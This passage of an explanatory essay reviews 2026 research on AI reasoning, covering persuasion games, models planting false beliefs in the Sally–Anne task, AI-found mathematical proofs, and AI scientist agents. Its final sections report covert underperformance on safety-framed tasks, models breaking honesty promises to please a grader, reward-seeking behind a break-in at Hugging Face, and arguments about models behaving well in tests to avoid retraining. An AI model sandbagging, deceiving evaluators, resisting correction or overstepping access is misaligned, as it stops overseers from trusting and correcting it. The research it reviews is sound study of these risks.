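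In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, while in the "hidden" version the persuader has to ask. Moore and colleagues compared how o3, a reasoning model, and human persuaders did against three kinds of target. The first was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal with the highest value.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
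|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target is the program, the revealed version is close to a logic puzzle, and o3 won about three times as often as people did. In the hidden version, o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. People asked the program more questions than o3 did and revealed about half as many facts. Models showed a similar weakness on GSM-Agent, where they could solve maths problems when given the premises but often failed when they had to search for the premises themselves.

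Against human targets in the hidden version with assigned values, however, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still won half the games. Its messages in those games would have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and they may have been willing to go along with o3 when two proposals looked equally good. They almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same facts, so o3's success came more from their cooperation than from tricking them.

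These experiments show that a model can persuade cooperative people without working out what they think. They are weaker evidence that o3 lacked theory of mind, because its failure against the program could also have come from poor planning, poor memory or difficulty with such an unhelpful partner. The results with human targets are also uncertain. Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values, and o3's 94 per cent comes from only 18 games.

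### Changing beliefs without talking

Persuaders can also influence people's beliefs by controlling what those people see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) studies this by reversing the Sally–Anne test. In the standard test, the model predicts where Sally will look for her marble, but here it has to make her believe the marble is somewhere it isn't, for example by sending her out of the room and then moving it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

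Slater and colleagues gave 600 of these tasks to six models and to 40 people, who each did 15. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to beat the people, though its success varied more between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. False beliefs were harder to create than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. If it succeeded with 90 per cent of true beliefs, for instance, it would succeed with about 60 per cent of false ones.

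They also turned each task into written questions about a finished story, so we can check whether the short test predicts success at the longer task. The test would have overstated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability, since the model's odds of creating a false belief were only about an eighth of its odds of answering the corresponding questions correctly. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. Written tests may therefore become a better guide as models improve, at least for tasks as simple as these.

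The characters in this experiment go where the model sends them and believe what they see. The model never has to discover what they want or overcome their suspicion, so the tasks resemble the revealed version of Moore and colleagues' game more than the hidden one. GPT-5's success shows that a model can plan several steps ahead to deceive someone when it knows the rules and the starting position. Logical reasoning probably helps with that kind of planning. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5 could do the same to a wary person whose beliefs it would have to discover.

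### Reasoning switched on and off

The cleanest test of whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive would have the same model try to persuade people, with its reasoning switched on for some and off for others. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest comparison is *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models persuade other models.

In one of their tests, persuading models argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that a target model had answered correctly. Reasoning before writing the argument did not reliably make the three models tested both with and without it more persuasive. When the target saw only the finished argument, reasoning lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B.

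Arguments became much more persuasive when the target could also read the persuader's reasoning. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text.

| What the target read | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| Argument alone | 46.3% |
| Argument and the persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Argument and meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Argument and random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
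| Argument and its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Argument and another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better. Content still mattered, since the target was harder to persuade when the reasoning came from a different model and might contradict the argument. But most of the gain evidently came from length. We can't infer from these figures how human readers would respond, because people would surely notice a page of random tokens. Reasoning first made the target models 3 to 10 points less likely to give up a correct answer.

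Reasoning might help persuasion indirectly if it improved a model's understanding of other minds. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at questions about other minds, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no consistent advantage. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another in every pairing, and worse on the third in most comparisons.

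### Persuasion over weeks or months

All of this evidence from human participants comes from single texts or short exchanges, most of them about politics. The manipulation that worries risk assessors may last much longer. A scammer who spends months gaining a victim's trust has to learn what the victim wants, keep track of earlier lies and decide when to ask for money. Planning, theory of mind and deduction could all matter more in such a scam than in a fourteen-minute chat.

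The way the effects fade supports this objection. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Anyone who wants a lasting change of opinion would probably have to persuade the same people repeatedly, which would take the memory and persistence that long autonomous tasks also require.

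But some harmful persuasion needs to work only once. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had kept the original donations. A fraudster could likewise profit from a single conversation with each of thousands of people, without planning any conversation far ahead.

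In a short conversation, a persuader can also make false claims with little risk of being caught. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Over several months, a victim can check facts, compare stories and ask friends for advice. A persuader would then have to keep its claims consistent with one another and with whatever the victim discovers, and deduction would help with that far more than it does in a short conversation.

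## Which abilities predict research

Deduction is only one of the skills research takes. In the discovery of Neptune, it helped most with calculating where the unseen planet should be. Astronomers also had to decide that the discrepancies in Uranus's orbit were worth investigating, come up with the idea that an unknown planet caused them, search the sky, and recognise the planet among the stars.

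Deduction helps with the other stages too. Researchers use it to work out what a hypothesis predicts, and therefore which experiment could refute it. But they can't deduce which problem is worth a year's work, which hypothesis to propose, or which premise to give up when a prediction fails.

A logic score should predict research ability best in mathematics, where the finished product is a chain of deductions. The study of Americans who took the SAT by the age of 13 is consistent with this: those with higher mathematics scores had more patents and scientific publications. AI systems produced several major mathematical results in 2026, and accounts of that work show how much of it was deduction.

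### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, a point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, it has twelve. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away. Finer grids allow more. Erdős showed that a well-chosen grid has at least

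*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

such pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. As *n* grows, *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances. Since ε doesn't shrink as *n* grows, the ratio of unit distances in these sets to those in Erdős's grids of the same size grows without limit.

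The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model instead used larger number systems from algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by mathematicians, notes that this idea was not entirely new but was hard to make work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agrees in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model invented nothing fundamentally new. Several experts also thought a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such a proof usually needs insights that apply to other problems.

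The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI systems have an advantage because they can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed. That may have mattered a lot here, since most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to spend months trying to disprove it. The result therefore seems to have depended not only on deduction but also on persistence and knowledge of another field, which a short logic puzzle doesn't test.

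According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the model generated the proof "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. However, the newsletter Natural 20 points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts it made or what they cost. If a hundred other attempts failed, the theorem is still true, but the model is less reliable at mathematics than one successful attempt suggests.

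### Finding a proof and checking it

Two later results show how different finding an argument is from checking one. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map is defined by polynomials, and a certain determinant calculated from its derivatives is a non-zero constant, then other polynomials reverse the map. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. A model could easily be good enough at deduction to check the counterexample and still have no chance of discovering it.

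The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, was almost the opposite case. Mathematicians had already proved it in about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a version of the proof that a computer can check, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under its staff's direction. People had supplied the theorem and its proof, and the agents translated the argument, filled in missing steps and kept a huge project consistent. They also found errors in the published proof, most of them minor. Deduction matters most in this kind of research, but the agents also needed the organisation that any long autonomous task requires.

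### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the year's results combined both kinds of work. The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for complex numbers *s* whose real part is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly ½. The position of the zeros determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

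In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of non-trivial zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from at least 41.6 per cent. A staff member had challenged Claude to attempt the full problem, and the partial result was a by-product. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October and human experts worked through the argument. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

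Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a setting where something similar might succeed. After that, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. For example, the proof needed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Nobody could have reached that idea about what might work by applying rules of inference to the statement of the problem, though deduction then had to confirm it.

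The amount of human direction varied greatly between AI results in 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which shows what a model and an expert can do together. Nobody has tested how far Claude would have got with a less able partner.

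Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one.
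4. Several independent programs accept the proof, so a bug in any one of them can't explain the result.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The last three checks are purely formal, so programs can carry them out. The first needs people who understand both Lean and number theory, since no program can confirm that a formula captures what a mathematician meant. Torres describes a case in which such a mismatch mattered. Three researchers found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, did not correspond to the written proof.

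A correct proof can also teach people little. Alpöge released no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, cites Tao's remark in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Williams, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

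AI systems are already useful for judging people's arguments. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Were these the easy problems?

A sceptic could say that AI had succeeded only on mathematical problems that happened to suit it. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been with Erdős's problems, many of which are unusually easy to state. If AI systems attempt thousands of problems and people hear only about the few they solve, the systems will look more capable than they are.

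The Riemann proof largely answers this objection. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI before AI solved it. Still, mathematicians had chosen the problem 167 years before the proof and had spent much of that time working out why it mattered. The other results I have described also answered questions that people had posed, so they are weak evidence of how well AI systems choose problems themselves.

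### Ten billion billion curves

Search can be productive even without a new idea. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs, scores the results and builds on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians said that an expert in the right area might have reached any single result with a few months' work.

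A search for unusual elliptic curves shows a limit of this approach. These curves have equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its rational solutions, or 0 if there are only finitely many. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported on 19 November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They found three with a rank of at least 32.

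All the new curves came from slicing a suitable surface in the right way, a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Li has since found more surfaces that work. But more records can't settle the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit, because any finite list of curves is compatible with a limit just above its highest rank. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks an answer would need a new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

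This is a limit on what fast search and reliable deduction can achieve alone. People have not solved the problem either, so it isn't evidence that AI systems can't have new ideas. Alpöge, who had helped find the first curves of rank 30 and 31, announced the Riemann proof the day after the column appeared.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning in science

Experimental scientists have to decide what to measure, the results may be ambiguous, and they can't check their conclusions by compiling them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents handle these difficulties in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The runs used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds.

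Some tasks, such as simulating molten silica, had a well-defined procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had a limited amount of a solution and had to identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents, heating the sample and watching for changes.

To separate knowledge from reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues wrote two sets of short questions for each domain. One set tested the facts that a task required, and the other tested the inferences. They used the psychometricians' curve, σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), to estimate each model's knowledge *K* and reasoning *R* in each domain, then predicted its chance *p* of completing the full tasks with an equation of the form

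log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = λ*K* + ψ*R* + other terms,

where the other terms cover the task, the scaffold and the detail of the instructions. The weights λ and ψ can differ between domains and levels of difficulty.

Better reasoning predicted more success in all 16 combinations of domain and difficulty, with weights (ψ) between 0.48 and 5.76. For a model with an even chance of success, reasoning one standard deviation higher raises that chance to 62 per cent at the lowest weight and above 99 per cent at the highest.

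The paper is inconsistent about how much reasoning explains overall. The main text attributes 41.4 per cent of the explained variance to reasoning ability, while the abstract attributes the same figure to the choice of model. An appendix attributes 45.2 per cent to knowledge and reasoning together. The choice of model clearly mattered much more than the scaffold, which accounted for about 1.5 per cent, but reasoning's separate share is uncertain. With only three models, it is also hard to tell whether Claude succeeded because it reasoned better or for some other reason.

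The reasoning questions were also specific to each domain, so they were closer to APTBench's questions from successful agents' work than to a general logic test. The closest of the eight domains to a logic test required the agent to work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. A reading of 2 ohms could come from one 2-ohm resistor, two 1-ohm resistors in series, or two 4-ohm resistors in parallel, so the agent had to take more measurements to rule out possibilities. This task required almost no scientific knowledge beyond the rules for combining resistors.

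The table compares results on the resistor networks with the easiest version of each of the other tasks, using the same scaffold throughout.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out resistor networks | 73% | 47% | 0% |
| Identifying ions | 56% | 16% | 6% |
| Identifying molecules from spectra | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Planning the synthesis of a molecule | 88% | 78% | 85% |
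| Running an atomic force microscope | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Simulating materials | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Placing a molecule on a surface | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Building a machine-learning model | 100% | 80% | 53% |

The models' ranking on the logic task roughly matched their ranking on the other tasks. Claude came first or tied for first on every other task, and GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-4o on three, tied on three and lost on one. But the logic task was a poor guide to a model's absolute performance on the other tasks. GPT-4o solved none of the networks in the logic task, yet it planned 85 per cent of the simplest syntheses.

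### Right answers by an unscientific route

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in records of the runs with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgment, and link the steps that depended on each other. On a sample of 25 records, its labels agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

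| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| It obtained a result and ignored it | 68% |
| It formed a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested a hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The agents were therefore much better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On separate parts of the tasks, they similarly scored highest at finding information and carrying out procedures, lower at reasoning, and lowest at checking results. Judging results seems to have been their weakest stage of research.

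Someone following a fixed procedure may not need every reading, so ignoring a result is not always a mistake. The agents ignored results in 82 per cent of records for procedural tasks and 60 per cent for tasks that depended on hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents did not adapt their reasoning to the problem. The lower figure suggests that they adapted a little, though 60 per cent is still high for work that depends on evidence. The exact rates are doubtful, because an appendix gives a figure higher than both, reporting that Claude and GPT-4o each ignored evidence in 88 per cent of records. It also reports that they revised beliefs after contrary evidence in only 4 and 1 per cent of records respectively.

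In another experiment, agents started with part of the record of an earlier run. One or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results on procedural tasks. On tasks that involved identifying ions or molecules, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. Giving them most of a failed run on these tasks cut their success rate to 12 per cent or less, so they seem to have had great difficulty abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning.

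Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer does not make such work scientific. If an agent ignored evidence against its conclusion and happened to be right, nobody knows whether it will be right about the next sample. This is a strong reason to check an agent's conclusions before trusting them, but a weaker reason to think the agent is useless or harmless, because a user who can test the answers independently may not care how the agent found them.

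Newer models may also behave differently. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, long before GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games from feedback.

### Research on AI

AI research, the kind of research most closely tied to risk, sometimes has a quick and objective test, as mathematics does. For example, researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a new training method reaches a target score. The machine-learning task in the table above also had such a test, because the agent had to build a model that met fixed standards of accuracy. All three systems did better on this task than on identifying ions.

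*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's assessment from early 2026 that agents were exceptionally strong where verifying progress and trying many approaches take few resources. METR also found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. METR's later time-horizon measurements showed a similar weakness at work that needs judgment.

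Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better at improving AI. Williams considers this possible because the proof's mathematics seems similar to the optimisation that improves AI models. But Williams allows that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for the parts of AI research where tests are quick and need little computing power. A researcher can try thousands of ways to speed up a short program, but a large training run takes weeks and far more computation, so someone has to choose a few promising experiments and interpret unclear results. A mathematics score is a more doubtful guide to those abilities. In the transfer experiments, training on mathematics sometimes improved coding and sometimes made it worse,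 which is another reason to be cautious about relying on such scores.

A model's output also depends on its willingness to do the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

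### Questions without a mechanical check

Some research questions can't be tested in practice, such as how best to govern an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Cooper and colleagues call the ability to make progress on such questions by argument "conceptual reasoning". They worry that models will be worse at it than at mathematics, because developers train models mostly on tasks with reliable feedback. If so, AI could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities before it could do much to reduce the risks.

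Their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which they developed in collaboration with Anthropic, combines three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | rates arguments against positions in philosophy, AI risk and other subjects | 1,461 arguments | 60% |
| ACCoRD | gives probabilities or preferences, which should be consistent | 567 constraints | 20% |
| DTBench | answers multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions or copies of the model | 407 questions | 20% |

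ACCoRD measures consistency, which is close to formal logic. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a new law will pass and a 40 per cent chance that it will pass and work, the model has made a mistake whatever the law is about, because both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. But a perfectly consistent model can still have absurd beliefs, just as a valid deduction can start from false premises. LMCA is meant to measure whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, which a consistency test doesn't cover.

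A score of 0 means random guessing. Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. That puts the practical ceiling of the index at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of DTBench questions correctly, but the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below the ceiling.

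The index ranked some models differently from other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many outside benchmarks but not on the index, as did the leading models from two other companies. Choosing a model by its general scores would therefore sometimes have missed the company's best conceptual reasoner. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because Fable 5 refused some questions and Cooper and colleagues substituted Opus 5's answers.

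Conceptual reasoning improved steadily over the same period as mathematics and coding, which supports the case for a general ability. But separate abilities could also rise together if newer models are better at each of them, and Cooper and colleagues did not report how closely the index correlates with mathematics or logic scores among models of the same age.

LMCA also depends heavily on the judgment of Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. Where other researchers rated the same arguments, they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, which suggests the ratings reflect more than personal taste. Researchers from a similar background could still share blind spots, though, and a model would lose marks for avoiding them. The index measures only how well a model judges arguments that others have written, while a researcher has to come up with new ones. Cooper and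 colleagues hope to add a test of that later.

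## The argument that better logical reasoning itself creates risk

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that better logical reasoning is itself a cause of danger. It warns researchers trying to improve the logic of language models that a model with better logic will also work out more about itself, such as whether someone is testing it and what will happen if it fails. If this is right, logic scores could matter for AI risk even if they are a poor guide to persuasion or research.

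Situational awareness is an AI system's capacity to recognise what it is, understand how people train and use it, and reason strategically about its circumstances. Sahoo and colleagues divide it into five levels and propose tests for each, which they call the Mirror Test after the experiment that checks whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror.

| Level | What the system can do | Example of a test |
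|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-recognition | identify itself as an AI | A friend suggests meeting for coffee. Does the model explain that it can't come? |
| 2. Context recognition | tell a test from ordinary use | Does it answer the same question differently in a casual chat and in an exam? |
| 3. Training awareness | understand how its developers trained it | Is it better at predicting the effects of its own kind of training than of other kinds? |
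| 4. Strategic awareness | reason about how its answers affect its future | Does it give up a truthful answer that would make it look unhelpful? |
| 5. Self-modelling | predict its own behaviour | Do its predictions match what it does? |

Some of this awareness is useful, since a chatbot that agreed to meet for coffee would mislead its user. Sahoo and colleagues worry mainly about levels 4 and 5, where a model might behave well in tests to avoid retraining and behave differently afterwards. Their level-4 test wouldn't reliably detect this. A model might give a pleasing but false answer because its training rewarded such answers, without recognizing that it was being evaluated.

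### Three routes to self-knowledge

Sahoo and colleagues describe one route for each kind of reasoning. In their main example of deduction, a model starts from the premise that developers retrain or withhold systems that fail safety tests. If a second premise is that the current conversation is a safety test, the model can deduce that failing could lead to its modification.

But the model first has to work out that it is in a test, and deduction won't establish that. In Sahoo and colleagues' example, the model reasons that safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions, that this conversation does too, and that it is therefore probably a test. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a curious teenager might ask the same questions. The argument treats "if *p*, then *q*" as "if *q*, then *p*", a mistake many people make in Wason's card puzzle. The inference is reasonable as abduction,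 but a model that got better at deduction alone would be less likely to mistake it for a proof.

The inductive route relies on patterns across many conversations. For instance, testers probe boundary cases more methodically than ordinary users, and questions become more varied once a model is public. A model that keeps no memory between conversations can't compare them, but it could still learn such patterns during training, which changes its parameters.

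In abduction, the model looks for the best explanation of what it observes about itself. If it knows nothing of events after a certain date and remembers no earlier conversations, it might conclude that it is a language model trained on a fixed collection of text. In another of the paper's examples, a model notices that it answers cautiously on certain topics and concludes that someone is monitoring it. This example is less convincing because the model's training alone would explain the caution.

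Sahoo and colleagues think that improvements in the three kinds of reasoning multiply. If δ_D, δ_I and δ_A are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction, the gain in awareness is proportional to

(1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1.

In Sahoo and colleagues' formula, an improvement of 0.9 in deduction alone gives 0.9, while an improvement of 0.3 in each of the three kinds of reasoning gives 1.3³ − 1, or about 1.2. The three kinds plausibly help one another, but Sahoo and colleagues assume the formula and do not fit it to any measurements.

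### The premises

The argument has four main premises:

1. Training that improves a model's reasoning about other subjects also improves its reasoning about itself.
2. Models already have some facts about themselves.
3. Better reasoning from those facts gives a model more knowledge of its training, its tests and its use.
4. A model with enough of this knowledge can act strategically against its developers' wishes.

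To support the first premise, Sahoo and colleagues point out that a valid rule of inference is valid whatever the subject. But a reasoner may apply the same rule well to one subject and badly to another. Content affects how well both people and language models apply logic, and gains from training on logic puzzles did not carry over equally to every subject. Self-directed reasoning would probably improve somewhat, but experiments are needed to show how much, and Sahoo and colleagues report none.

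The second premise holds for today's leading models, which can usually name their developer and state when their knowledge ends. The argument depends on this premise because inference has to start from facts. A SAT solver, for example, is very good at deduction but has no situational awareness. A newer model might therefore know more about its situation than an older one because it was trained on more text about AI systems, even if its logic is no better. Sahoo and colleagues reply that keeping such text out of the training data wouldn't be enough, since conversations also contain clues, but they suggest that limiting a model's access to facts about itself might slow the process.

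The proof of the third premise assumes that a better reasoner never loses a conclusion it could already reach. This is true of deduction, but in abduction a better reasoner may drop a bad explanation, such as the one about being monitored. Better reasoning could therefore leave a model with fewer but more accurate beliefs about itself. This would not be very reassuring, because accurate beliefs are more useful for deception.

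The fourth premise requires a propensity as well as a capability. In Sahoo and colleagues' account, the model moves from training awareness to strategic awareness by deducing that it should satisfy its evaluators, since test results decide whether it stays in use and staying in use is valuable. Nothing the model learned at earlier levels establishes that staying in use is valuable, although they describe this step as pure deduction from those levels. A model that wanted its developers to find and correct its faults could use the same facts to decide to reveal them.

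Sahoo and colleagues could answer that a model needn't value staying in use for its own sake, because staying in use helps with almost any long-term goal. But the model would still need a long-term goal that its developers would want to change. Awareness helps such a model hide its aims, but doesn't explain where they come from.

### Reinforcement learning as a common cause

Developers often improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat approaches that succeeded. If this training also strengthens unwanted traits, better reasoning and worse behaviour could appear together without either causing the other.

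Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω*s*. Since the average of ω is 1, the trait changes by

average of ω*s* − (average of ω) × (average of *s*) = Cov(ω, *s*).

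Suppose that in 40 per cent of its answers, a model guesses what the grader, the process that scores answers during training, will reward. If a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely, their share rises to 48 per cent. This calculation gives the same result whether guessing caused the higher scores or merely accompanied something else that did. Evolutionary biologists use a more general version, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a trait.

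Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for being correct. Across training runs, the suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. When they were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. During training, agreeing with the suggestion had often led to the right answer and therefore to a reward.

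A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. This differs from reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A game-playing program that spins its boat in circles for points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of a reward. A model can also be reward-seeking while behaving as intended, for example when it decides not to cheat because it expects the grader to notice. Meinke attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to reward-seeking because the models were pursuing a high score and training had surely never rewarded hacking into another company.

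Pleasing the grader and doing what developers want usually lead to the same behaviour, so a model's behaviour alone doesn't show which it is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

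They applied this method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it learned from any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time. Believing the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though it also believed the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task.

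These results are hard to explain by better inference alone. Both versions had learned from documents what the grader wanted, so the late version didn't have to work it out. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences about programming style, while their choices between users, company leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a tendency to please the grader in particular, not just the ability to apply what the model had learned.

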